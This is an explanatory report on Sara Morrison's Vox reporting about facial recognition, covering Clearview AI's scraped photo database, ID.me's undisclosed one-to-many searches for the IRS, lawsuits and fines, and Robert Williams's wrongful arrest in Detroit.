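# Sara Morrison's reporting on facial recognition, Clearview AI and police surveillance

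## Morrison's beat at Recode and how facial recognition works

Sara Morrison is a technology journalist who covered privacy, personal data and later the regulation of large technology companies for the American news site Vox from 2019 to 2023. Her early work there appeared under the name Recode, a technology site founded by Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg in 2014 and folded into Vox by Vox Media in May 2019. Facial recognition software compares faces in images to verify or find out who someone is. It became a national political issue in the United States during Morrison's first year in the job. In January 2020 the *New York Times* exposed Clearview AI, a startup that had built a database of billions of photographs by scraping websites, which means copying their material automatically and in bulk. By that June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all stopped or paused sales of facial recognition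 software to police.

Recode hired Morrison to report for Open Sourced, a project on privacy and personal data. About two years later, Vox promoted her to senior reporter covering antitrust scrutiny and regulation of Big Tech. Chris Roush, in *Vox/Recode taps Morrison to cover Big Tech regulation, antitrust*, praised her privacy stories and listed some of her other subjects: cybersecurity, the Capitol riot of January 2021, and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. His list does not include facial recognition. Before Vox, Morrison had covered technology for Vocativ and written for publications including the *Atlantic*, *Nieman Reports* and the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

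Vox laid Morrison off in the week of 1 December 2023, according to *Vox tech reporter Morrison among those laid off* (Roush, 2023). She then became a correspondent at The Capitol Forum, covering antitrust news. Her staff page there, *Sara Morrison*, lists four years at Vox, which puts her arrival in late 2019. San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, almost certainly before she joined Vox.

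### Who wrote what at Vox

Open Sourced began covering facial recognition at about the time Morrison joined. A ten-minute documentary on the subject came out on 10 December 2019, and Explore AI Ethics' *What facial recognition steals from us* (2019) credits it to Vox, Open Sourced and Recode. Its premise was that the meaning of a human face had changed within five years because researchers at Facebook, Google and elsewhere had nearly perfected software that recognizes faces.

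Two relevant articles are certainly Morrison's. The earlier, from January 2021, is about people facing charges over the Capitol riot. Pixel Envy's *Capitol Crimes Superstars*, a blog post rounding up coverage of the arrests, quotes it under her name. The quoted passage concerns Adam Johnson, who was photographed carrying the House speaker's lectern. A Florida newspaper, the *Bradenton Herald*, identified him. The criminal complaint cited pictures from his own Facebook account, and someone with a mutual friend called the FBI. In this account, people recognized Johnson from a photograph without a software match, and the rest of the evidence was on social media.

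In the later and more important article, *Here's how police can get your data*, Morrison argued that if a company collects and stores information about someone, the police can probably get it, even when that person is not a suspect. The article was out by 2 August 2021, when Proximity's *Here's how police can get your data* (2021) reposted its opening. Most of it covers other kinds of data, such as phone locations, search histories and emails, and the subpoenas, court orders and warrants that investigators use to obtain them. Facial recognition comes up in the part about buying data, which involves no court. Morrison wrote that Clearview's business was selling police access to a database of faces, largely scraped, and that the police could legally pay for it unless a city or state had outlawed facial recognition, "regardless of how flawed the technology behind it may be". That last judgment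 is her own, not a quotation from an expert. She gave Clearview only two sentences, then mentioned a bill that would have stopped police from buying commercially available data.

Rebecca Heilweil, not Morrison, wrote Vox's best-known article on Clearview AI, "The World's Scariest Facial Recognition Company, Explained", published on 11 February 2020. *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020) credits it to Heilweil in its footnotes, as does Ohio State University's *The world's scariest facial recognition company, explained* (2023), a student's reading note with a long extract. Records published by the ACLU of Northern California show that an office of the Department of Homeland Security reviewed a Vox article on Clearview the day the explainer appeared, and that the article's title began with the same words. Heilweil also wrote Vox's article of 10 June 2020 on IBM's exit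 from the facial recognition business.

Morrison may have written one or more of three other Vox articles, but without a confirmed byline this report credits them only to Vox. The first is a follow-up from late February 2020, whose headline linked Clearview to "everybody from ICE to Macy's" (ICE is the federal immigration enforcement agency). Wikipedia's *Clearview AI* cites it without an author. Gibbs Law Group's *Clearview AI Lawsuit* quotes what looks like the same article, on the theft of Clearview's client list, and credits only Recode. The second, from 11 June 2020, was about the sales pauses at Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. The third, from that July, was about how to ban a technology already in such wide use. Berkman Klein Center's notice of it, *How can we ban facial recognition when it's already everywhere* (2020), names an interviewee, Mutale Nkonde, but not the reporter.

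Copies of Vox articles often omit the author's name in this way. Even the copy of the police data article on Pocket, a service for saving web pages, has no byline, and one of its sentences is worded differently. The list of Morrison's articles may therefore be incomplete, and it doesn't show whether she also wrote about biometric privacy law, the protests of 2020 or the tax agency's use of facial recognition.

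### From a photograph to a name

Morrison's 2021 article calls facial recognition flawed without explaining how it works. That was reasonable in a guide to police access to data, but it makes the flaws hard to judge.

Research on automatic facial recognition goes back to the mid-1960s and took about three decades to move from universities into the mainstream, according to *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023). *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a May 2020 primer by Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, sorts the tasks by what they determine: whether an image contains a face, what kind of face it is, or whose face it is. Counting the people in a shop requires only the first, guessing a customer's age requires the second, and identifying someone requires the third.

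The software first finds the part of the image that contains a face. It usually then crops and rotates that part so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network turns the result into a faceprint, a list of numbers that can be compared with the lists from other faces. Modern systems often use 128 or 512 numbers, none of which is a measurement a person would recognize, such as the width of a nose. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

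The system then compares two faceprints. A common method treats each one as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions and measures the angle between them. If the arrows point the same way, the score is 1, and the score falls as they diverge. Two photographs of the same person almost never score exactly 1, because light, age, pose and camera all affect the faceprint. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats two faces as the same. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, which link a face to the wrong person, but makes the system miss more true ones. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and the right one depends on how much harm a mistake would do and to whom.

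One-to-one matching makes a single comparison to check whether two images show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. The result is yes or no. A one-to-many search compares one face with a whole database to find possible identities. The picture of the unknown person is the probe image, and the database of known faces is the gallery. The software scores the probe image against every faceprint in the gallery, then returns either every face that scores above the threshold or a ranked list of the closest candidates.

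Popular descriptions often confuse verification, which is a one-to-one comparison, with identification, which searches a database. EPIC's *State Facial Recognition Policy*, a page from a Washington privacy group, describes facial recognition as an attempt to "verify" individuals, then says in the next sentence that the software compares them with a database.

The difference matters because searching a larger gallery produces more false matches. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. On a phone's lock screen, it would let in one stranger in a million. If the same system, at the same threshold, searched a gallery of 3 billion faceprints, about the number of images Clearview said it held in early 2020, the expected number of false matches would be 3,000 per search. These figures are only an illustration. Operators of large galleries can set much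 stricter thresholds, and real errors are more common among people who look alike, in poor images and, in many systems, among women and people with darker skin. But at any error rate, the expected number of false matches is that rate multiplied by the size of the gallery, so good results at one-to-one matching are a poor guide to how well a system will search.

A system that always returns a ranked list of its closest candidates will do so even when the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, and then every name on the list is wrong. The top candidate is only the most similar face available, so an investigator has to establish by other means whether it belongs to the right person. That process went wrong in the arrest of Robert Williams, whom an algorithm from the company DataWorks Plus misidentified, according to *Resisting Face Surveillance* (Levendowski, 2022).

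A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the result depends heavily on who else is in the gallery. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* proposes testing systems on a well-defined lineup, so that the competing faces are known, and uses computer-generated faces in place of real people's.

One-to-many searching also reverses the usual order of an investigation. Police traditionally start with a suspect and look for evidence, but here they start with a large group of people, nearly all of them uninvolved, and look for a suspect among them. Morrison described the same reversal with other kinds of data, though her article does not extend the comparison to faces. With a geofence warrant, for instance, police obtain information on every device that was near a crime scene and then narrow it down. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told her that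 investigators were approaching companies "without a suspect".

### ID.me and the tax agency

In January 2022, the line between the two methods became a public issue because of a plan by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. The IRS had signed a two-year, $86 million contract with ID.me, an identity verification company. Security Magazine's *What the IRS got wrong about biometrics* reports that ID.me's system went live in stages from November 2021, with one short press release and almost no public reaction. Then the security reporter Brian Krebs drew attention to it. Under the plan, some taxpayers would have to give ID.me identity documents and a video selfie before they could do certain things on the agency's website, according to Axios' *IRS face recognition program raises hackles* (2022). Critics worried that data collected for one harmless-looking purpose would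 be used for others. Filing a return did not seem to require a photograph, according to SC Magazine's *IRS plans for facial recognition draw scrutiny from privacy, cybersecurity advocates* (2022), but the IRS site presented the selfie as the default.

ID.me defended itself by saying it did only one-to-one matching. Its chief executive, Blake Hall, said the company compared a user's selfie with the picture on that user's own document, and likened this to a bank teller checking a photo ID or an iPhone unlocking for its owner. He explicitly contrasted ID.me with Clearview. On 26 January Hall withdrew the claim that ID.me did only one-to-one matching. Axios' *ID.me CEO apologizes for misstatements on IRS facial recognition* reported that the company also used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare each new selfie with a database of earlier applicants, to catch people applying under several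 names. That is a one-to-many search, with the selfie as the probe image and past applicants as the gallery. The news site CyberScoop revealed that, before the admission, an employee had complained on an internal message channel that the company was "doing one thing and saying another".

Hall apologized and said that misleading people had never been the intention. Fight for the Future's *ID.me Lied About the Facial Recognition Tool it Sold to the IRS* (2022) accuses the company of lying. Hall's defense of the search itself has some force. One-to-one matching cannot catch a fraudster who holds five convincing documents in five names, because each selfie will match its own document. Only a comparison across applicants exposes the repetition. Hall also said that the system flagged a tiny fraction of selfies, that those people could still prove who they were, and that ID.me had told its government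 clients about the check.

ID.me had not told the public about this, however, and its bank teller comparison described only one-to-one matching, since a teller does not check each customer's face against everyone who has ever opened an account. ID.me still differed from Clearview in that its gallery came from people who had applied to use its service, not from scraping. But an honest taxpayer who resembled an earlier applicant could now be falsely matched and look like a fraudster using two names, a risk that one-to-one matching does not carry.

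AARP, the association for older Americans, reported that the IRS backed down in early February, months before the requirement was due to take full effect that summer. Biometric Update's *IRS debuts face biometrics and suddenly everyone is a privacy regulator* quotes a statement in which officials said they were "quickly pursuing short-term options that do not involve facial recognition". That wording ruled out both the comparison of a selfie with a driver's license and the search that had caused the scandal.

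## Clearview AI's database of scraped photographs

Morrison wrote the February 2020 follow-up that linked Clearview AI to "everybody from ICE to Macy's". *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), an engineering review that also cites a lot of journalism, lists the article under her name in its bibliography, dated 28 February. It is her earliest confirmed article on facial recognition and the only one mainly about Clearview.

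Morrison's report came late in the coverage of Clearview. Kashmir Hill had exposed the company in the *New York Times* on 18 January, after a tipster sent her something from a public records request to the Atlanta Police Department, as she recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Your Face Belongs to Us*. Hill established who was behind Clearview and what its app could do. Three weeks later, Heilweil's explainer told general readers how the app worked and included answers from the chief executive, Hoan Ton-That. Morrison wrote about Clearview's customers. Unlike Hill, she was following up another outlet's discovery, because BuzzFeed News had reported on the company's leaked client data the day before.

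### How a search works

Clearview's software copies photographs from public web pages and keeps the address of each page. Hot Air's *The secretive company that might end privacy as we know it* (2020) quotes a passage from Hill's article that names Facebook, YouTube and Venmo among millions of sources. Clearview computes faceprints from the photographs and adds them to the gallery. Nobody asks the people in the photographs for permission, and nearly all of them have no connection to any investigation.

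An officer who wants to identify someone uploads a probe image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The software searches the gallery and returns possible matches, with links to the pages they came from. The officer follows the links and looks for a name in a profile, caption or news story. A wrong caption can therefore mislead the officer even when both photographs show the same person, and no accuracy test of the software would reveal that mistake.

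MuckRock, a public records site, compares Clearview's database with the usual sources police already had, mugshots and driver's license photographs. Police add people to a mugshot file after arresting them, but Clearview's database includes people because someone put a picture of them online. According to Ohio State University's extract from Heilweil's explainer, a stranger may have posted the picture, and the app can return pictures that are no longer public. Ton-That told Heilweil that Clearview could not index private images, but that a formerly public one might still be searchable. Older police tools tended to need a face looking straight ahead, while Clearview's reportedly worked from many angles. Canada's privacy commissioner, Daniel Therrien, objected that the company was putting millions of innocent people "continually in a police lineup".

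Clearview's database has grown more than twentyfold. It held 3 billion faces when Hill learned of the company in late 2019, according to her talk at the University of Virginia School of Law. Clearview claimed more than 10 billion images by October 2021 and about 20 billion by May 2022, according to Marketplace's *Clearview AI settlement limits company’s sale of facial recognition tools* (2022). Pletcher (2023), in *Visual Privacy*, quotes a company figure of more than 30 billion, and Reason (2024) quotes one of 40 billion. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a 2026 Czech article, puts the total at 60 billion, and by October 2026 Clearview's website listed more than 70 billion. These figures come from the company and count pictures or faces, not people, and one person may appear in hundreds of them.

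A larger gallery is more likely to contain the person police are looking for. But at the illustrative error rate used earlier, growth to 70 billion faceprints would raise the expected number of false matches per search from 3,000 to 70,000. Clearview would need an error rate about 23 times lower to keep that number at 3,000.

Evidence on Clearview's real error rate came slowly. During 2020 the company claimed accuracy of 98.6%, 99.6% and 100%, based on tests by people connected to it. In October 2021 its algorithm ranked among the top ten of about 300 in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, but this was a test of one-to-one matching. Clearview also did well in the laboratory's one-to-many test the following month, but that test used galleries of millions of faces, not billions, and better pictures than a shop camera often provides.

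### The leaked client list

On 26 February 2020, The Next Web's *Clearview AI’s law enforcement client data stolen in massive breach* reported that an intruder had exploited a security flaw and taken Clearview AI's entire client list. Clearview said that it had fixed the flaw and that the intruder had not reached its servers.

The next day, BuzzFeed News reported from the leaked client data that more than 2,200 organizations in 27 countries had run searches, and that Clearview had signed paid contracts with ICE, the federal prosecutors' office for the Southern District of New York, and Macy's. ID Tech Wire gives a higher total of about 2,900 institutions, apparently because it includes those that had accounts but had not run searches. Both totals exceed the roughly 600 law enforcement agencies Clearview had previously mentioned. Ton-That had also described the software as "strictly for law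 enforcement". The Next Web's *Why were the NBA and Walmart using Clearview AI?* (2020) contrasted that description with the household names on the list.

An organization on the client list could have had a paid contract, a free trial or just one employee who was curious about Clearview. The headline of Morrison's article used the word "linked", which could cover all three, but both customers it named had paid. The example of Macy's is enough to refute the claim that Clearview served only law enforcement. Some retailers may also have shared video from their stores with Clearview. Pletcher reports that court filings name Kohl's, Home Depot, Macy's, Walmart and Best Buy in a suit that alleges this. A retailer's presence on the client list does not prove the allegation.

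The app spread through individual police officers as much as through their departments. According to a 2021 article by Hill, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Facial Recognition Pandora’s Box Has Been Opened. Now What?*, Clearview offered a free trial to anyone with an email address linked to law enforcement. Its emails to new users urged them to "see if you can reach 100 searches". BuzzFeed News later counted more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 public agencies who had used or tested the app before February 2020. Some had looked up their own friends and relatives. Officers could use the app without a department contract, so a police chief could honestly deny having one while the department's officers were running thousands of searches.

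### Public photographs and the Illinois law

Clearview defends its database primarily on the grounds that the photographs are public. Ton-That called the product "a search engine for publicly available images" and argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave the company a right to use them. Newcomb (2020) reports that Twitter told Clearview to stop collecting its data and delete what it already had. Google, Facebook and Venmo sent similar demands. But those demands were based on the websites' own rules, which a company can change or waive without asking the people in the pictures.

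The comparison with a search engine is only partly fair. Clearview and search engines both copy public pages and return links, but a Clearview user can search for a stranger with just a photo of their face, while someone searching the web for a person usually needs a name or some other detail to start with.

The stronger defense of Clearview is that it helps investigators. Officers told Hill that they had used the app to help solve cases from shoplifting to murder, and the *Times* later reported that it had helped identify child victims in abuse videos. In Florida, defense lawyers used it to find a witness whose evidence led to the dismissal of a vehicular homicide charge. The company's own success stories deserve more caution. In a promotional email to police across all 50 states, Clearview claimed to have instantly identified a terrorism suspect in New York, but the city's police department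 told BuzzFeed News that Clearview had played no role in the case.

The main legal challenge came from Illinois. On 28 May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Illinois affiliate and four other groups sued Clearview in state court there, according to the ACLU's case page. One of the four, the Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation, works with survivors of sexual violence, who may have good reason to fear that a stranger could identify them from a snapshot.

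The plaintiffs sued under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which lets individuals sue companies that collect their faceprints without consent. Section 15(b) requires a company to tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and to obtain a written release. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022), the plaintiffs alleged that Clearview had captured more than three billion faceprints without consent.

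DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc* lists four grounds on which Clearview asked the judge to dismiss the case. Clearview argued that Illinois courts had no jurisdiction because it had stopped doing business there, that BIPA did not regulate conduct outside the state, and that BIPA did not cover photographs. It also invoked the First Amendment.

The last two arguments depend on what a faceprint is. If computing one is just a way of reading a public photograph, a law against doing so without consent looks like a restriction on using public information. The plaintiffs treated it as capturing something from a person's body, more like taking a fingerprint. On that view, BIPA lets anyone look at a photograph, or even republish it, but requires consent for measuring the face in it. They argued that the law did not regulate speech directly, so the judge should not apply strict scrutiny, a test that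 few laws survive. They said it would pass intermediate scrutiny, an easier test that requires a law to serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

The judge let the case go ahead in August 2021, according to the ACLU of Illinois' *ACLU v. Clearview AI*. The two sides then settled, so no appeals court ruled in the case on whether the First Amendment protects Clearview's business.

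### What the 2022 settlement changed

The judge signed the settlement on 11 May 2022. Its main term permanently bars Clearview from giving most businesses and other private parties nationwide access to its faceprint database, according to ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*. Clearview may still sell them its matching software for use with other collections of photographs. It also had to stop giving free trials to police officers acting without their department's authority.

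Illinois got stronger terms for five years. Until about May 2027, Clearview may not give state or local agencies there, including the police, access to the database. It must also try to filter out photographs taken in or uploaded from Illinois. Residents can ask the company to block their faces from search results, but they have to send it a photograph.

Federal agencies and police in the other 49 states could still buy access to Clearview. The Verge's *Clearview AI agrees to permanent ban on selling facial recognition* (2022) noted that the agreement formalized steps Clearview had already taken. Hill had reported a year earlier that the company had closed private companies' accounts while continuing to gain government customers. The settlement therefore made a voluntary change enforceable but left the company's main business in place. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, said in The Record's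 *Clearview AI agrees to block US commercial access* that Clearview could no longer treat people's biometric identifiers as "an unrestricted source of profit". His wording was accurate, since Clearview could still profit from them under restrictions. Morrison had written in August 2021 that police could pay for Clearview unless their city or state had outlawed it. This was still true almost everywhere, because there was no federal law on the subject.

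### The class settlement and European fines

A separate group of class actions against Clearview were consolidated in a federal court in Chicago. Under a June 2024 settlement, class members would share 23% of the company's value if it went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could demand cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue until September 2027. The settlement would have given people who objected to the database a financial interest in its commercial success.

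The district court approved the deal on 20 March 2025. On 13 July 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated that approval and sent the case back, because the nationwide class had no separate representatives. People in Illinois can claim $1,000 or $5,000 per violation under BIPA, while most other Americans have no comparable right, so the two groups could reasonably disagree about how to divide the money.

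European regulators have gone further, at least formally. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may not compute a faceprint from a photograph merely because the photograph is public. In an early case, a man in Germany who rarely shared pictures of himself asked Clearview what it held on him and learned of two images he had not known existed. After a year of correspondence, Hamburg's data protection authority ordered the company to delete his faceprint, according to Gupta's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The order applied only to him. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Because the company has no office in the EU, these fines are hard to collect and orders are hard to enforce. Vlačihová considers the case a test of Europe's enforcement tools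 and thinks the test is not going well.

In Britain, Clearview is still disputing whether the law applies to it. The Information Commissioner's Office fined the company about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal overturned the decision in October 2023 because Clearview's clients were foreign law enforcement agencies. On 7 October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction and let Clearview's appeal proceed on that basis. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that, a year later, the company was arguing that its technology does not monitor behavior and that a deletion order could end its business.

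UK data protection law can apply to a foreign company if its work relates to monitoring the behavior of people in Britain. Clearview reasonably argues that a single search is not continuous surveillance, but the results can bring together years of photographs showing where someone went and with whom. Deleting the faceprints of people in Britain would also be difficult, because a faceprint does not indicate where the person lives.

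Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage. "Untargeted" means gathering faces in bulk, without looking for anyone in particular, as Clearview does. However, the Act covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose results someone uses there, so a company that sells only outside the EU may escape the ban.

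### Federal contracts and a new search tool

The US government has been buying more from Clearview. In September 2025 ICE signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million, the company's largest federal deal at that point. The Department of Homeland Security said it would use the software only to identify child predators and to investigate assaults on officers. Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, followed in February 2026 with a one-year, $225,000 contract for 15 licenses. The contract's stated purposes, "tactical targeting" and "strategic counter-network analysis", are much broader than solving a particular crime.

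The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a smaller customer, published a notice in 2026 seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations, without competing bids. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found from the bureau's records that it had already been using Clearview for months.

ICE also has an app, Mobile Fortify, which officers point at someone's face. FlowingData (2025), summarizing a report by 404 Media, says the app draws on government databases, while Clearview searches pictures from the web. An agency with both could combine what the government knows about a person with what that person or anyone else has posted online.

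On 10 September 2026, *Wired* reported that Clearview was testing an AI tool. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes it as a way to extend a face search into automated research on someone's background and associates. Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, writes that it could also find possible addresses, employers, aliases and social media accounts.

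The prototype would automate work that officers now do by following links. That could save time and might expose a false match by showing, for example, that the supposed suspect lives a thousand miles away. But if the first match is false, the tool will collect information about the wrong person, and a detailed profile can make a mistaken identification look better supported than it is. Police have already failed to check for such errors without the tool, as when a false Clearview match led to the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, for fraud in North Dakota.

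## Police searches, protest surveillance and wrongful arrests

The false match with Angela Lipps did so much damage because police had little else to connect her with the crime. Morrison's January 2021 article on the Capitol riot, by contrast, covers people whom investigators could often identify in several ways. Her account of Adam Johnson's arrest involved no software match. His picture with the lectern had spread so widely that people online joked that his name was "Via Getty", from the photo credit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, a newspaper reported that social media users had also named him. Johnson's own posts supported the identification but did not lead to it.

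MPR News' *'THIS IS ME'* (2021) reports that many rioters posted selfies from inside the building, described their experience to journalists and readily admitted being there when questioned. In some cases agents used license plate readers to confirm their travels. But officials believed that more than 800 people had entered, and not all of them had been as open about it.

Face searches are most useful for finding people who have not yet been identified. Axios' *The FBI is tracing a digital trail to Capitol rioters* (2021) cites a 26% rise in Clearview searches in the days after the riot, though federal officials would not say whether the technology had contributed to any arrest. The increase does not show how many people the searches identified or misidentified. Outside researchers were searching too. Michael Sheldon of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Rappler that facial recognition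 was "a great tool" and that he had passed possible names to the FBI.

The later arrest of Stephen Chase Randolph did begin with a face search. According to a summary of an affidavit by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a search with an openly available tool led agents to his girlfriend's Instagram page, where he appeared in pictures. The agents found his full name through Facebook accounts and then checked it against state driver's license records.

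### The protests of 2020

Police had used the same technology on Black Lives Matter protesters the previous summer. Marketplace's *How constant surveillance puts protesters at risk* (2020) describes people being arrested well after the event, some of whom had committed crimes, and warns of mistaken identity and a chilling effect on free speech. *Black Lives Monitored* (Arnett, 2023) discusses Derrick Ingram, a New York protest organizer whom police accused of shouting into an officer's ear through a megaphone. Police used facial recognition to find him, and in August 2020 dozens of officers surrounded his apartment.

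The software identified the right man in Ingram's case. Critics objected to police using it to track down a protest leader over a minor confrontation, so better accuracy would not have answered them. After the Capitol riot, Issie Lapowsky of Protocol, quoted by Pixel Envy, noticed that people who might oppose these tools at a peaceful rally now felt justified in using them. Breaking into the Capitol is different from marching down a street, but police who search a photograph of a crowd don't know in advance which faces belong to lawbreakers. They can also use a tool acquired for a riot at later marches.

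None of Morrison's three confirmed articles on the subject is about a wrongful arrest, but such arrests are the best evidence for her remark that police could buy access to Clearview no matter how flawed the technology was.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Fifteen months later police arrested Robert Williams, a Black father of two from suburban Farmington Hills, who had been nowhere near the store. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* calls it the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false facial recognition match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives the most detailed account. It presents Williams's side, and Detroit settled without admitting liability, but James Craig, the police chief at the time, called the detective's work "sloppy".

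The thief spent two minutes in the store, mostly with his back to the cameras. In March 2019 an investigator chose a dim still in which a cap partly hid the thief's face and submitted it as the probe image for a facial recognition search. Nobody rejected it, because Detroit's police had no policy on facial recognition and so no minimum standard for pictures. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the police had not followed up in the five months before the face search, which was their first step.

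The Michigan State Police ran the search and sent back Williams's name with a photograph from an expired driver's license. His current license photograph was also on file but had not come up as a likely match, which was a reason to doubt the result. The report left out the similarity score and the other candidates. It included a warning, in capital letters, that the result was only a lead and did not amount to probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

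Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. By then the department required its examiners to assess the quality of each probe image and have a colleague review each lead. But the new rules did not cover earlier searches, and detectives outside the intelligence unit did not have to know them.

Bussa tried to show a photo lineup to the store's employees, but none took part. He then showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the store and had seen the thief only in the same poor video. Another detective had already told her about the facial recognition match. She compared the lineup with a still from the video and picked Williams while Bussa, who knew which picture was Williams's, stood a few feet away.

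That day Bussa wrote a request for an arrest warrant, describing the search result as a "hit". He did not mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness, or that the matching photograph was out of date. A sergeant from the timekeeping office with no investigative experience approved the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved it in August without having received the video. All three relied on a request that omitted most of the reasons to doubt the case.

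In September 2019 the department prohibited facial recognition searches in cases of nonviolent theft, but nobody revisited the Williams warrant. Officers arrested him on 9 January 2020 in his driveway, in front of his wife and daughters, aged five and two. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, said in an NPR report carried by WFAE (2020) that the police had never asked Williams for an alibi. Williams did have an alibi, since he had been driving home from work, outside Detroit.

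The next day, Williams held the still up beside his own face. The investigators questioning him realized their mistake but said they had no authority to let him go. He spent about eight more hours in a cell, for a total of about 30 hours in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 23 January but kept the right to bring it again.

### False matches and measured accuracy

The gallery in this search held about 50 million photographs, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan wants answers about state's use of facial recognition technology* (2019). It included mugshots and every driver's license picture in the state. Biometric Update notes that Michigan has only about 8 million adults, so many people appear more than once.

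At the illustrative error rate used earlier, one false match per million comparisons, a search of 49 million photographs would return about 49 false matches. Even if the software also found the thief, about 49 of the 50 results would be wrong. An error rate of one in a billion would reduce the expected number of false matches to about 0.05, but the stricter threshold needed to achieve it might also exclude the thief, because a shadowed face under a cap may score poorly even against a picture of the same man.

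Craig once guessed offhand that police who relied on the software alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. His guess is compatible with the high accuracy that vendors advertise, because he was talking about searches that use frames from security cameras. PBS reported in 2020 that in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leading algorithms were more than 99% accurate when matching good head shots to other frontal pictures.

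The best algorithms have improved since then. In NIST results from early 2025, software from the Japanese company NEC came first in one-to-many searches, with an error rate of 0.07% on a gallery of 12 million people, though blurred frames from shop cameras remain much harder to match. DataWorks Plus, the contractor in the Williams case, provides a program that runs other companies' algorithms, and NEC is one of the two suppliers whose algorithms it recommended to customers.

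NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences found more false matches among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia than among Eastern Europeans, sometimes 100 times as many. In its complaint, the ACLU restates this as a claim that Black people are up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. That is broader than the finding, which came from comparing people from different countries in one-to-one matching. In one-to-many searches, some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups. The study also used good photographs, so it could not show how large the gap would be with surveillance pictures.

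NIST has continued to publish false match rates by sex, age and region of birth as companies submit new algorithms. The gaps between groups vary greatly from one algorithm to another, but false matches generally remain more common among women, older people and people born in Africa or Asia. In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory's test results for the algorithm police use to search the UK's national police database became public. At one setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people overall and 9.9% for Black women.

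The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how a facial recognition system led staff at the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found higher rates of false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

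### Why a lineup cannot confirm a match

A photo lineup is useful evidence when police have some other reason to suspect one of the people in it. If a license plate leads them to an innocent man, he will probably look no more like the thief than the other five people in the lineup. A witness who recognizes no one and guesses then has only a one in six chance of picking him.

Facial recognition removes that protection. The software has searched millions of pictures for someone who resembles the thief, so if it finds an innocent man, he is likely to look unusually like the thief. The other people in the lineup need only be similar in age, build and general appearance. A careful, honest witness may then choose the innocent man because of the same resemblance. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this a "rigged lineup".

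Some invented figures show how much weaker lineup evidence is when an innocent suspect looks like the culprit. If witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent one 10% of the time, the guilty suspect is six times as likely to be picked. If they pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the lineup adds very little. Police who count the search and the lineup as two pieces of evidence are largely counting the same resemblance twice. In Williams's case, the lineup did not test memory at all, because the contractor was comparing one set of pictures with another.

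### Detroit's new rules

Williams sued in 2021. The settlement took effect on 28 June 2024, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce it for four years. It was filed with the court's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Detroit also paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

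Detroit's police may now search only still images, and only when investigating a violent crime or a first-degree home invasion, so the theft of five watches in the Williams case would not qualify. The intelligence unit must reject unsuitable probe images, and two examiners and a supervisor must approve any lead. Their report must disclose how many other photographs of the same person were in the gallery. In the Williams case, this disclosure would have drawn attention to the newer license picture that the search had missed.

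The rules for lineups are stricter still. Police need independent, reliable evidence against someone before putting that person in one, and they may not use the photograph the search returned. The witness must have seen the suspect in person. An officer who does not know which picture shows the suspect presents the photographs one at a time, which makes it harder for the witness to choose the closest likeness. A search result and a lineup identification together still cannot justify an arrest. Detectives need further evidence and written approval from two commanders, and they must give the search records to the prosecutor if anyone is charged.

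Detroit also agreed not to search for people solely because of their political views or their presence at a lawful event, a rule that applies to protests. It agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

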